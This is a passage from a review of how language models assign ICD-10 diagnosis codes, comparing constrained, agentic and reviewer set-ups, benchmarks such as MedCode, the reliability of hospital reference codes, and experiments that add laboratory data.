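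Zhang and colleagues scored their model once over the full code set and once over only the roughly 1,000 codes that occur in the test data. On outpatient notes, the restriction raised precision from 62.2 to 74.8, while recall stayed at 73.3. On hospital notes, precision rose from 57.3 to 61.8 and recall stayed at 57.1. The restriction removed wrong codes but did not recover any that the model had missed. A hospital would not get this gain in precision, because it can't know in advance which codes its next patients will need.

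Developers also have to retrain the model when the code list changes each October, while a system that looks up codes in a file needs only an updated file.

### Reviewing another system's suggestions

A language model can also accept or reject codes suggested by a classifier, a neural network that reads a note and scores each code in a fixed set. Researchers trained such classifiers before they used language models. The classifier suggests only valid codes if its set is current.

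Akkhawatthanakun, Narupiyakul and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Agentic AI to Automate ICD-10 Medical Coding*, compared two roles for four language models on 19,801 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. The models either wrote their own codes or reviewed 15 codes that a classifier called PLM-ICD suggested for each patient. The table shows the smallest and largest changes in precision. The last two columns are calculated from the other two.

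| Set-up | Codes per patient | Precision | Right codes | Wrong codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 15.0 | 55.8% | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, writing | 5.9 | 1.5% | 0.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, reviewing | 4.0 | 55.1% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing | 9.8 | 34.6% | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reviewing | 7.9 | 52.6% | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Akkhawatthanakun and colleagues conclude that language models work better as reviewers than as writers, and the increase from 1.5% to 55.1% is large. They stress that Llama removed 73% of the wrong suggestions, but it also removed 74% of the correct ones. About 56% of the suggestions it rejected were correct, much the same as for those it kept, so its review was no better than picking four of the classifier's 15 suggestions at random. Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse than chance. The study did not measure recall, which would have shown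 the loss of correct codes. It also did not report the precision of the classifier's own four most confident codes, which would have been the fairest comparison.

The reviewers did better on summaries of under 3,000 characters, where well-configured systems reached 50 to 60% precision and the classifier 18 to 25%. A patient with a short summary may have only a few codes, in which case most of the 15 codes that the classifier always suggests will be wrong.

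Reviewers may also have lost points for rejecting codes that the hospital billed based on notes outside the summary, which would penalize careful reviewers more than careless ones.

Newer systems keep this division of labor but try to call the language model less often. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026), a trained model proposes ten candidate categories for each diagnosis, and the system calls a language model for only some diagnoses.

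### Walking down the code tree

The ICD-10-CM hierarchy allows stricter control. The model starts at the top and picks chapters, then sections, then categories, and so on until it reaches a billable code, instead of writing the code itself. At each level it sees only the branches that exist. Boyle and colleagues tried this in 2023 by prompting existing models. Singh, Torres and colleagues (2026) trained a model for it in *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction*.

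The system gives Qwen3 4B, a small open model, two tools. One shows the options directly below the branches the model has chosen so far, and the other records its next choices. The software rejects any choice that was not shown, so the model cannot assign a nonexistent code. For a patient with documented high blood pressure, the model chooses the chapter on circulatory diseases, then hypertensive diseases, then I10. Working down the full hierarchy takes 12 to 14 turns, however many codes the patient has.

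Limiting the model to valid codes did not by itself make it accurate. Without training, it scored a micro-F1 of 0.001 with the same tree and restrictions, mainly because it failed to follow the procedure. After training on 5,000 notes, it scored 0.527 on a set of 15,761 codes, compared with 0.483 for the best of three conventional classifiers that Singh and colleagues retrained on the same data. The advantage was larger for macro-F1, which gives rare codes the same weight as common ones, at 0.256 against 0.099. The tree contained only codes that occur in the database, about a fifth of the full list, so a hospital's version would have many more wrong codes to choose from.

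During the descent, the model's recall fell at every step, from about 0.8 at the chapter level to 0.49 for complete codes. It usually found the right region of the tree but often missed the exact diagnosis. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in models that write codes freely, whose near misses mostly occur at the last level or the one before it. Its remedy is to open the branch around the code that the model first wrote and consider the alternatives there, which cannot recover the right code if it lies in another branch.

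Some omissions result from information missing from the discharge note, not from the tree. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the reference codes were I10 and E78.5 (hyperlipidemia). The model found I10 but never opened the branch containing E78.5 because the note did not mention a lipid disorder.

In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, models also tended to assign too many codes, including codes for symptoms that a coded diagnosis already explained. One model misread a result for hemoglobin, the blood's oxygen-carrying protein, as hemoglobin A1c, which reflects long-term blood sugar, and wrongly gave the patient a diabetes code. Searching down the code tree would not have prevented this error, because the diabetes code itself is valid.

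### Refusing codes the model has not looked up

The closest imitation of a human coder is an agent, a model that decides for itself which reference to consult next. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, built one with nine tools:

- five searches, covering the Alphabetic Index, the drug table, the neoplasm table, the index of external causes, and the codes below any given heading
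- a lookup that returns a code's full entry in the Tabular List
- a search of the official coding guidelines
- a submission tool for the final codes
- an optional list of suggestions from PLM-ICD, switched off in the main runs

The software records every code that a search returns, and the lookup and submission tools reject all others. Yock and colleagues call this rule discovery gating. Even if a model correctly produces N17.9 from memory, it cannot submit the code until a search has returned it.

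They tested the agent on two sets of MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. One had 150 summaries, chosen so that rare codes were well represented. The other had 153 summaries with injury or external-cause codes, which usually come in groups. For example, a patient who falls at home may need one code for the fracture, one for the fall and one for the place. The table gives micro-F1 scores. Three columns show Claude Opus 4.6 without tools, as the free agent, and inside CodeSeeker, a workflow with a fixed order of steps. The last column shows PLM-ICD, a classifier. Rare codes appear up to 100 times in the classifier's training data, uncommon ones up to 1,000 times, and common ones more often.

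| Codes | Opus, no tools | Opus, free agent | Opus, fixed workflow | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All: rare | .182 | .354 | .560 | .227 |
| All: uncommon | .285 | .425 | .483 | .471 |
| All: common | .498 | .577 | .607 | .656 |
| Injury set: rare | .142 | .276 | .010 | .256 |
| Injury set: uncommon | .249 | .363 | .027 | .375 |
| Injury set: common | .050 | .280 | .013 | .435 |

Tools roughly doubled the F1 score on rare codes, including for the other two models in the comparison. They helped much less with common codes, which models have memorized better. Qwen 3.5 Plus did slightly worse on these with tools (.546) than without (.566). The fixed workflow outperformed the free agent on the general set but failed almost completely on injuries, because its searches did not return the accompanying codes for cause and place.

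Yock and colleagues never ran the agent with the gate switched off, so their results don't show how much of the rare-code gain comes from searching and how much from the gate. They argue that switching it off would only let invented codes back in, and they regard the gate as a filter, not as the source of the improvement. Their figures leave room for doubt. On rare codes, tools raised Opus's recall only from .322 to .399, but raised its precision from .127 to .317. That corresponds to about 93 correct rare codes instead of 75, and about 200 wrong ones instead of 520. The fall in wrong codes alone would account for roughly two thirds of the gain in F1.

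Yock and colleagues assign each wrong code to a frequency band by how often it occurs in the training data. A nonexistent code never occurs there, so it presumably counts against the rare band. Some of the 320 or so wrong codes that disappeared were probably invented, and a simple check against the published list would have removed those too. A run with that check but without tools would show how many. Without that run, the experiment shows that the whole package helps but not which part does.

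Over a full run, the searches returned between 63,000 and 178,000 codes, depending on the model. The agents submitted under 4% of them, and between 36% and 56% of the submitted codes were right. With Opus, the searches returned an average of about 450 codes per patient, and the agent submitted 12. The agents had looked up 74 to 95% of the wrong codes in the Tabular List, which gives each code's official description and instructions, before submitting them.

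Looking up a code shows that it exists and what it means, but the agent still has to decide whether it applies to this patient. Making more searches did not help with that decision. Kimi K2.5 made the most searches and tied with Mistral Large 3 for the lowest precision, 36%. The order in which codes were found was a slightly better guide, since all six models tended to find correct codes earlier in a session than wrong ones.

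With injury codes, the agents failed at an earlier stage. Of the codes they missed, 66% to 86%, depending on the type, never appeared in any search result. For example, agents seldom searched for the place of occurrence, because the requirement to code it comes from the coding rules and the note may contain nothing that prompts the search. Agents that found the right base code almost always got the final character right, and errors in that character made up at most 3% of the misses.

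Giving models suggested codes does not reliably improve their coding. When Yock and colleagues provided a list of suggestions from the PLM-ICD classifier, GPT-5.2 did better on rare codes, because it had searched too little without the list. Opus did worse, making 31% fewer index searches and checking the classifier's suggestions instead.

One case shows how subtle the remaining judgments can be. The discharge diagnosis was colitis versus appendicitis, and the history mentioned sleep apnea. Opus searched the index for all three, read the guideline on uncertain diagnoses and coded both bowel conditions, as the reference did. It left out a code for the raised white cell count, reasoning correctly that this was part of the inflammation. It also added G47.33 for the sleep apnea, which counted as an error because the hospital had not billed it. Yock and colleagues consider the choice defensible.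 Whether it is right depends on whether anyone treated or monitored the apnea during the stay, which the code's entry in the Tabular List doesn't show.

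## Benchmarks on hospital notes: how often models match professional coders

Benchmarks on hospital notes, unlike the recall tests, require a model to find the diagnoses itself, decide which to report, and code them. The best model on a benchmark updated in late October 2026 scores just under 64%. Researchers have blamed such scores on invented codes and missing laboratory data, but few have measured how much either contributes.

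### MedCode in October 2026

*MedCode*, a benchmark from the model-testing company Vals AI, covers 2,755 de-identified hospital stays. The model receives the discharge summary, progress notes and consulting clinicians' notes, which is more than most studies provide. Two certified coders coded each stay independently and then settled their differences together. They could look up codes in Codify, a professional search tool, but could not use AI models. Vals AI does not mention giving the models a search tool, so they apparently write the codes from memory.

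As of October 29, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 63.57%. Scores have risen over the years, but newer models do not always beat older ones from the same developer:

| Developer | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 63.57% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.80% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 56.07% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.51% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 59.06% | Gemini 4 Argon | 58.80% |
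| OpenAI | GPT 5.1 | 52.73% | GPT-6 Astra | 48.49% |

Vals AI does not explain these drops, but one possible cause is its limit of 30,000 output tokens per record. Opus 5.5 used about 45,900 tokens per record and Opus 5 about 19,100, so longer reasoning may have cut some of the newer model's answers short. The limit can't explain every drop, because GPT-6 Astra used only about 17,700. More reasoning also doesn't seem to help much, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.13% with extended thinking and 48.24% without it.

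Vals AI sorts the results for each reference code into correct, mismatched and missing, and most errors are missing codes. The best models do poorly even when only the three-character category has to be right. Models in the recall tests often knew the category but got the ending of the code wrong, whereas in this benchmark their usual error is to leave out the diagnosis entirely. If newer models write shorter, more selective lists, that would also lower their scores, but this is a guess.

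Models do well at coding type 2 diabetes (E11.9), high blood pressure (I10) and acute kidney failure (N17.9). They do badly on depression (F32.A), mental health generally and the Z codes, which record circumstances such as being a former smoker. Nearly all models do better on the principal diagnosis than on secondary ones. Vals AI left out the childbirth codes because de-identification made scoring them unreliable.

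The breakdown starts from the coders' list, so it does not count codes that a model added without support. Vals AI also does not report how many of the mismatched codes do not exist.

Missing laboratory tables probably don't explain these scores. The coders seem to have worked from the same notes as the models. If so, the models could read the evidence for every reference code. Consistent with this, the codes that models get right include N17.9, a diagnosis that depends on creatinine. Because of this design, MedCode can't show whether laboratory tables would help a model match codes that a hospital assigned from the full record.

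Vals AI also gives no human score to compare with the 63.57%, such as how often the two coders agreed before they discussed their differences.

### Eleven models and a list of terms

Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi (2025) write in the discussion of *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* that current models are "vulnerable to hallucinations" and have no access to laboratory results and vital signs, which human coders use. They did not test either claim in their experiment.

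One benchmark used 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV for each of ten common diagnosis categories, including sepsis, chronic ischemic heart disease and high blood pressure. Eleven models assigned a primary code and any secondary codes to each of the 1,500 summaries. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on average. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over the ten categories.

| Model and task | Category (I25) | Subcategory (I25.4) | Most specific level (I25.42) |
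|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all diagnoses | 39.1 | 27.4 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4o, all diagnoses | 21.5 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout, all diagnoses | 17.3 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, primary diagnosis only | 16.3 | 13.0 | 7.5 |

These models are now more than a year old. The input also explains much of the result, because the models did not receive the summaries themselves. Mustafa and colleagues first ran each summary through cTAKES, a program that recognizes medical terms, and gave the models only those terms, each with the number of times it appeared and a label marking it as affirmed or denied. This made the prompts shorter and cheaper.

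Reducing the notes to a list of terms also removed much of the information a coder relies on. The list does not show whether "acute kidney injury" came from the discharge diagnoses or from the history of an earlier stay. It also does not show which condition led to the admission, which may be why the scores for the primary diagnosis are so low.

Numbers probably disappeared as well. The paper describes terms, counts and affirmed-or-denied labels, but no values. In that format, "creatinine rose from 0.9 to 1.9" and "creatinine stable at 0.9" would look much the same, with creatinine marked as affirmed. Discharge summaries often quote the important laboratory results, so the preparation likely removed measurements the models could have used. The study included no run with the values restored, so the effect of removing them is unknown.

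The evaluation also did not measure hallucination, because F1 treats a nonexistent code and a wrong valid code alike. The prompt may have encouraged malformed codes by requesting the format ###.###, which has no room for the seventh character that many injury codes need.

Mustafa and colleagues may well be right about both weaknesses, but their scores are evidence only that these models coded badly from lists of terms.

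### Unconfirmed diagnoses in older models

The best count of unsupported codes comes from a smaller study of models that are now outdated. *Extracting International Classification of Diseases Codes from Clinical Documentation* (Simmons, Takkavatakarn and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with one human coder on 50 inpatient notes from VLab, the teaching platform of the coders' association AHIMA.

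The coder found 165 distinct codes. Every model produced more, from 221 for Gemini Advanced to 658 for Llama 2 70B. At least 493 of Llama's codes, about three quarters, were not among the coder's.

GPT-4 agreed with the coder most often, on 15.2% of codes, ahead of Claude 3 with 12.7% and GPT-3.5 with 12.4%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. The models did better on the primary diagnosis, where Claude 3 reached 26% agreement and a kappa of 0.25.

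Simmons and colleagues then looked for the causes of the discrepancies in a random tenth of the sample. For GPT-4, 60% of the discrepancies were diagnoses that no provider had confirmed. For Claude 2.1, 35% were hallucinations and 22% were codes for symptoms that a more specific diagnosis already covered. For GPT-3.5, 25% were codes that were too general.

A tenth of 50 notes is a very small sample, and a single coder decided what was right. A second coder might sometimes have disagreed about what counts as unconfirmed, since inpatient rules let coders report a diagnosis that the doctor still calls "probable" at discharge. But the result agrees with Hou and colleagues' larger count for a fine-tuned model, in which unsupported codes were also the most common error.

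These older models mostly added extra codes, whereas the main error on MedCode is leaving codes out. Both findings can hold, because a model can add ten unsupported codes and still miss five that the coder found. Simmons and colleagues counted the added codes, but Vals AI's breakdown covers only the codes coders assigned.

### A test that supplied laboratory results but withheld the diagnosis

Naliyatthaliyazchayil, Muthyala and colleagues did give models laboratory results in *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* (Journal of Medical Internet Research, 2025). For each of 300 MIMIC-IV patients, they pasted five sections of the discharge note into public chatbots: chief complaints, past medical history, surgical history, laboratory results and imaging. They left out the primary diagnosis and used it as the answer key.

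| Model | Primary diagnosis named correctly | ICD-9 code correct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 90% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 40% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 85% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 79% | 15% |

Poor recall surely explains some of the gap between the columns, but the columns also apply different standards. For the diagnosis, a program compared the wording of the answer with that of the record and accepted any answer above a set level of similarity. An answer that named the right disease but the wrong type could pass, while its code would be marked wrong.

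The codes also came from ICD-9, which American hospitals no longer use for billing. Most of the sampled records used this older list, so Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues converted the rest from the newer one. A code in one list often has no exact equivalent in the other.

Doctors diagnose from laboratory results and scans, but coders may not code findings that no provider has interpreted. The study therefore measured diagnostic skill and memory for codes together, on a task that coders don't perform. It also had no comparison run without the laboratory section, so it cannot show whether the laboratory results helped.

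Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues call hallucination a central concern but do not report how many codes were nonexistent. Their F1 scores for coding are very low, between 0.024 and 0.122. These scores seem to come from comparing the codes each model gave for the primary diagnosis with the patient's full list of codes, which would count every secondary diagnosis as missed.

### Getting the whole list right

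*Tasks over Application Manuals* sets the strictest standard, because its main measure for coding is whether the model's set of codes is identical to the hospital's. The test covers 1,000 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries averaging 12.85 codes each. The researchers gave GPT-5 the 2019 coding guidelines, Alphabetic Index and Tabular List in four ways, from a single search to a series of specialized agents.

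| Access to the manuals | Identical set | Precision | Recall | Primary diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 1% | 52% | 33% | 42.7% |
| Repeated searches | 1% | 59% | 37% | 45.7% |
| Browsing tools | 1% | 58.9% | 26.8% | 20% |
| Specialized agents | 0.7% | 59.9% | 27.4% | 50.1% |

The 1% exact-match rate makes performance look worse than it is, because a single missing or extra code spoils the match. If a coder had a 90% chance of getting each of 12 codes right, independently of the others, the full set would be right only 28% of the time, and at 80% per code, only 7%. Precision and recall are more informative here, and they show that GPT-5 missed about two thirds of the hospital's codes even with access to the manuals.

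The prompts for the two search set-ups included the instruction to "prefer conservative omission over guessing", which may explain some of these omissions. The instruction is sensible for billing, but it lowers recall when the hospital's coders had evidence that the model lacked.

The researchers also traced 25 failed coding attempts by the version with browsing tools. In 22, the model chose a wrong term or code family early on and then worked consistently within the wrong branch. In the other three, it stopped before going through the secondary diagnoses. The researchers labeled each attempt by its first visible mistake, so an attempt that started in the wrong branch and later skipped six diagnoses would count only as a wrong-branch error. This probably understates the omissions, which the low recall suggests were common.

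### How far the reference codes can be trusted

The researchers note that disagreement between coders lowers the highest possible score on the exact-set test, but they doubt that it explains results this low. How much it explains depends on how often professional coders agree, and estimates of that vary widely.

At the high end, a 2006 study that Mustafa and colleagues cite found that coders following standardized guidelines agreed on up to 87% of principal diagnoses at the category level. This is an easy comparison because each patient has only one principal diagnosis and only three characters have to match. Agreement is lower for full lists of codes. For *RuCCoD* (2025), a Russian dataset, three experts coded the same 500 records, and at least two of them agreed on only 50% of the distinct codes assigned.

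The most useful evidence comes from MDACE, a project in which coders recoded part of MIMIC-III, the older MIMIC database. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compared the new codes with the hospital's original ones and found an average overlap of 37% per document, although the coders were free to consult the original codes.

Li and colleagues then ran the classifier PLM-ICD on the same patients and scored it against both sets of codes. Of its eight most confident suggestions, 78% were right against the hospital's codes and 55% against the new codes. Its micro-F1 was 0.60 against the hospital's codes and 0.50 against the new ones. The model and the patients were the same, so the difference comes from the reference codes.

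The new coders would have scored badly on the usual benchmark. They assigned 11.6 codes per document, while the hospital assigned 17.5. If the 37% is the share of the hospital's codes that the new coders also assigned, their F1 against the hospital would be about 0.45. If it is the share of codes on either list that appear on both, their F1 would be about 0.54. Either way, the classifier matched the hospital better than the new coders did, presumably because it was trained on that hospital's codes.

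The new coders used ICD-10, and their codes were automatically converted to ICD-9 for the comparison, which caused some of the disagreement. Still, the result suggests that models trained on MIMIC have an advantage when tested on MIMIC.

*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* reports a similar result on 207 outpatient notes, each coded by two experts, with a further step to settle disagreements. PLM-ICD, a classifier trained on inpatient records, scored an F1 of 24.8 out of 100, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.0 with a one-line prompt and no training on the task. The change from inpatient to outpatient notes accounts for some of PLM-ICD's drop in score.

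In the same test, the best score with the simple prompt was only 43.0, even though every reference code came from the note that the model read. Accepting codes that matched the reference only one or two levels above the final one raised that score to 53.8. Such near misses can matter clinically. For example, I11.0 and I11.9 differ in whether a patient with hypertensive heart disease has heart failure.

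### Codes that the hospital missed

Reference lists also leave out codes that the notes support. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, looked for such gaps in MIMIC-III. They used a program called MedCAT to find diagnoses in the discharge diagnosis section of each summary, then checked whether the hospital had assigned the matching codes. They estimated that 0% to 35% of cases were missing for each of the ten most common codes, including 16%, or 3,312 cases, for high blood pressure, the most common code.

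A program produced these estimates. A qualified coder and a doctoral student checked a sample of the codes that the program had found and the hospital had not assigned, and judged about 88% of them correct. The hospital may also have left out some blood pressure codes deliberately, since high blood pressure with chronic kidney disease takes a combined code.

When the hospital misses a code, a model that correctly assigns it scores lower on precision. If a patient's notes document high blood pressure but the reference list lacks the code, the model's correct code is scored as an error, just like an unsupported one. Studies that count every extra code as over-coding therefore overstate how often models over-code.

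### Codes with no evidence in the note

Some codes have no supporting evidence in the notes, which affects recall. Li and colleagues asked medical professionals to mark the evidence for every code, including procedure codes, in 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. They found evidence for 2,223 of 2,422 codes. The other 8% were spread over roughly 60 summaries.

Z87.891, the code for former smokers, lacked evidence most often. Some codes for much more important diagnoses also lacked it, including sepsis, acute respiratory failure and, in two patients, unspecified acute kidney failure (N17.9). The true share of codes without evidence is probably above 8%, because the annotators started from the hospital's codes and accepted indirect evidence such as a medication, which coders may not use to infer a diagnosis.

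Li and colleagues attribute most of these cases to mistakes by the hospital's coders. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute them to parts of the chart that are missing from the public database. Both explanations are probably right for some of the codes, but the summaries alone are not enough to tell which applies to a given code.

Either way, a model that guesses N17.9 from a raised creatinine gains a point, although the coding rules forbid that inference.

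An earlier study by Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi, *Large language models vs human for classifying clinical documents*, shows how missing evidence affects human coders. The researchers collected 802 MIMIC-IV summaries where two automated methods had missed the hospital's code for the main diagnosis. They showed 100 of these to five experienced coders and to ChatGPT 4. Each time, they asked for a yes or no on whether a given category applied, and the correct answer was always yes.

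The five coders scored 47%, 35%, 22%, 15% and 10%, and ChatGPT 4 scored 22%, the same as the median coder. Three of the coders recognized none of the 32 sepsis cases.

These results do not show that ChatGPT 4 codes as well as a typical professional. The sample consists of cases in which two other methods found nothing, so it must contain many summaries that lack the evidence, yet answering yes every time would have scored 100%. Mustafa and colleagues also note that the coders had no other documents and could not contact the doctors.

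### What a perfect reader would score

In Li and colleagues' sample, the average summary had 16.15 reference codes and contained evidence for 14.82 of them. A perfect reader who assigned exactly those 14.82 codes would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.96, so the reference codes without evidence would lower the F1 by roughly 0.04.

If the hospital also missed codes at the rate that Searle and colleagues estimated for high blood pressure, the perfect reader would add about 2.6 correct codes per patient that count as errors, and the F1 would fall to about 0.88. This estimate is rough because it mixes two versions of MIMIC and applies one diagnosis's rate to all diagnoses.

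GPT-5's best result on the exact-set test was a precision of 59% and a recall of 37%, for an F1 of about 0.45. Missing evidence and missed codes therefore account for only a modest part of its errors. Disagreement over what to report could account for much more, since professional coders who coded MIMIC-III again would have scored around 0.5. About 60 of the 150 summaries have at least one unsupported code, so even a perfect reader could probably match the exact set for only about 60% of them, which is still far above 1%.

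MedCode avoids most of these problems because its coders wrote the reference codes for the benchmark and agreed on them. Its scores are the better guide to how well current models read notes, though they don't show which codes a model adds.

### Which errors the studies count

The table lists the kinds of error that each study of patient notes separates.

| Study | Errors it separates | Invented codes counted | Unsupported codes counted |
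|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Missing and mismatched codes | No | No |
| Mustafa and colleagues, eleven models | None | No | No |
| Mustafa and colleagues, five coders | Missed codes only | No | No |
| Simmons and colleagues | Unconfirmed diagnoses, codes that are too general, redundant symptom codes, hallucinations | Yes, as hallucinations | Yes |
| Naliyatthaliyazchayil and colleagues | None | No | No |
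| *Tasks over Application Manuals* | Wrong branch, early stop, missing required element | No | No |

Only one of the six benchmarks counts either kind of error, using five notes from a 50-note sample and models from 2024 or earlier. None of the published benchmarks covered here gives a rate of invented codes for current models working from notes without tools.

That rate would be easy to calculate. Vals AI already has the answers of more than a hundred model versions on 2,755 records, and a short program could check every code against the official list for the year. Counting unsupported codes would take more work, because a coder would have to read the notes for each code that a model added and decide whether a provider had documented the condition.

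## Experiments that add laboratory results, vital signs and other missing information

Several groups have added laboratory values, medication lists or further notes to a coding model's input and measured how much more closely its codes matched the hospital's. Most of the gains are small. The notes already contain much of the added information, and the usual scores don't capture some of the best uses of a measurement.

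### What a discharge summary leaves out

Discharge summaries in the MIMIC databases have a section called Pertinent Results, in which the doctor reports selected laboratory values and scans. Only the database tables contain the full series of values, the time of each one and the results the doctor left out. If a summary gives creatinine as 0.9 on admission and 1.0 at discharge, a model given only the summary cannot detect that it reached 1.9 on the third day.

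*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) is a project in which professional coders recoded part of MIMIC-III and highlighted the words that justified each code. In 302 hospital stays, 87.3% of the 3,934 highlighted passages came from the discharge summary, 9.3% from physicians' notes and 1.5% from radiology reports. That fits Li and colleagues' later finding that the summary contained evidence for 92% of codes in MIMIC-IV.

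The 12.7% outside the summary is only a rough guide to what a model misses by reading the summary alone. The coders stopped once they had enough evidence for a code, so they may have cited a passage in another note even when the summary also supported the code. In one chart, one coder assigned I46.9 (cardiac arrest) from the word "asystole" in the summary, while another relied on "cardiac arrest" in a consultation note.

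The results are quite different for professional-fee coding, which covers the bills for clinicians' own services. In 52 of the charts, a second team marked all the evidence they could find. Only 28.5% of it was in the discharge summary, while 37.4% was in physicians' notes and 22.8% in radiology reports. Part of the difference arises because this team was instructed to mark repeated mentions of the same condition as well.

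MDACE provides evidence about missing notes but not missing measurements. Its coders worked from written documents, not laboratory tables, and the project excluded nursing notes because coders may not assign diagnoses from them. The database also lacked operative notes for more than 37% of the stays, and Cheng and colleagues say this accounts for a third of the hospital's codes that their coders did not assign.

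Measurements are also missing when software drafts a note from a recording of the visit. Cohen and colleagues, in their Amazon paper on questions to clinicians, compared drafts from 3,000 American primary-care visits with the clinicians' final notes. Of the facts missing from the drafts, 32.0% were examination findings or vital signs that nobody had spoken aloud, and 32.9% were details such as doses and history that existed only in the patient's electronic record. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the facts into categories and no human coder checked the results.

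### An early test with normal and abnormal flags

The most direct test of laboratory and vital-sign data is *Multimodal Machine Learning for Automated ICD Coding* (Xu, Lam and colleagues, 2018), which used 44,659 MIMIC-III admissions and predicted 32 common codes. A neural network made predictions from the notes, decision trees made predictions from the database tables, and the system took a weighted average of the two.

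For each of 753 laboratory tests, the decision trees received only a flag for normal or abnormal, not the actual value. If a patient had the same test several times, the flag matched the majority of the results. A test that nobody had ordered counted as normal. Heart rate, blood pressure and body mass index were also converted to flags of this kind. Temperature, breathing rate and oxygen saturation were not included.

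This format discards most of the information that matters for diagnosing a condition such as acute kidney injury. For example, a patient's creatinine might be 0.9, 1.9, 1.6, 1.1 and 1.0 on five successive days, with a laboratory upper limit of 1.2. Three of the five results are normal, so the flag is normal, even though the rise on the second day meets the usual criteria for acute kidney injury.

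The table shows the scores as Xu and colleagues added each component.

| Input and method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes only | .6569 | .5429 |
| Notes, with label smoothing | .6908 | .6054 |
| The same, plus laboratory and vital-sign flags | .6925 | .6107 |
| The same, plus medications and cultures | .6929 | .6137 |
| Notes, with label smoothing and guideline keywords | .7632 | .6813 |
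| The same, plus all tables and a diagnosis matcher | .7633 | .6867 |

Label smoothing is a training technique that keeps a model from assigning too high a probability to its answers. The guideline keywords are disease terms from clinical guidelines, and the system counts them in each note.

Laboratory and vital-sign flags raised micro-F1 by 0.0017 and macro-F1 by 0.0053, gains small enough to be chance differences in training. The paper's main result is a micro-F1 of 0.7633, compared with 0.6569 for the plain text model. Label smoothing contributed 0.0339 of that 0.1064 gain, the guideline keywords 0.0724, and the tables and diagnosis matcher together 0.0001.

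The flags did help the system rank patients. The macro-averaged AUC, which measures how reliably a model scores patients with a code above patients without it, rose from .9010 to .9136. The flags moved some patients up or down the ranking, but seldom far enough to change whether the system assigned a code.

The choice of codes also limited the possible gain. The 32 codes include ones for acute kidney failure, anemia and low platelets, but none for abnormal sodium or potassium. Many of the others, such as those for former smokers, depression and an earlier bypass operation, have little to do with laboratory tests.

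### Laboratory values and notes in one prompt

A newer experiment avoids the crude flags by using a language model, which can take actual values as input. In *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned each patient's age, sex, latest 20 prescriptions and up to 25 laboratory tests into a short text, with abnormal results first. They gave Google's MedGemma 27B this text, sections of the discharge note, or both. They left the model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its internal representation of the text, a method called probing.

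The classifier's task was much easier than coding. It had to choose the category of the principal diagnosis from seven options, such as infection, acute kidney failure and chemotherapy. The 13,645 MIMIC-IV admissions all had one of the ten most common principal diagnoses. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on MIMIC-III, with seven categories drawn from the older codes. The table shows the percentage of patients the classifier put in the right category.

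| Input | MIMIC-IV, strict | MIMIC-IV, lenient | MIMIC-III, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results, prescriptions, age and sex | 85.1 | 89.3 | 68.5 |
| Notes | 87.7 | 91.3 | 66.3 |
| Both | 88.9 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

The lenient score counts an answer as correct even if it confuses acute kidney failure with hypertensive heart failure, or hypertensive heart failure with a category that combines heart attacks and chest pain. A doctor may see these conditions as related, but they are different principal diagnoses on a bill, so the strict score is the relevant one here.

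On MIMIC-IV, adding the structured data to the notes raised strict accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, or about 24 of the 2,047 test patients. The difference was not statistically significant. The notes already included the Pertinent Results section, so the model had some laboratory values even without the structured data.

The 3,000-character limit on prompts may also have hidden part of the benefit. When a prompt was too long, the program kept whole sections in a fixed order of priority that did not include the hospital course or Pertinent Results. Adding a laboratory table could therefore push out the part of the note that explained it.

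The gain on MIMIC-III was much larger, at almost eight points. When Liu and colleagues gave three older classifiers the same added text, the classifiers also gained five to ten points on MIMIC-III, but their scores on MIMIC-IV changed by about half a point or less. The difference may be due to poorer notes in MIMIC-III. For 1,056 of its 13,137 admissions, the program extracted no note sections, so the tables were the only information for these patients.

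Liu and colleagues found similar evidence when they removed every word that named one of the seven diagnoses, such as "sepsis" or "heart failure", and retrained the classifier. Accuracy from notes alone fell from 87.7% to 86.7%, while accuracy from notes and structured data together stayed at about 89%, so the gap doubled to 2.4 percentage points. Neither change in accuracy was significant on its own after correction for multiple tests, but it makes sense that measurements help more when the notes don't name the disease.

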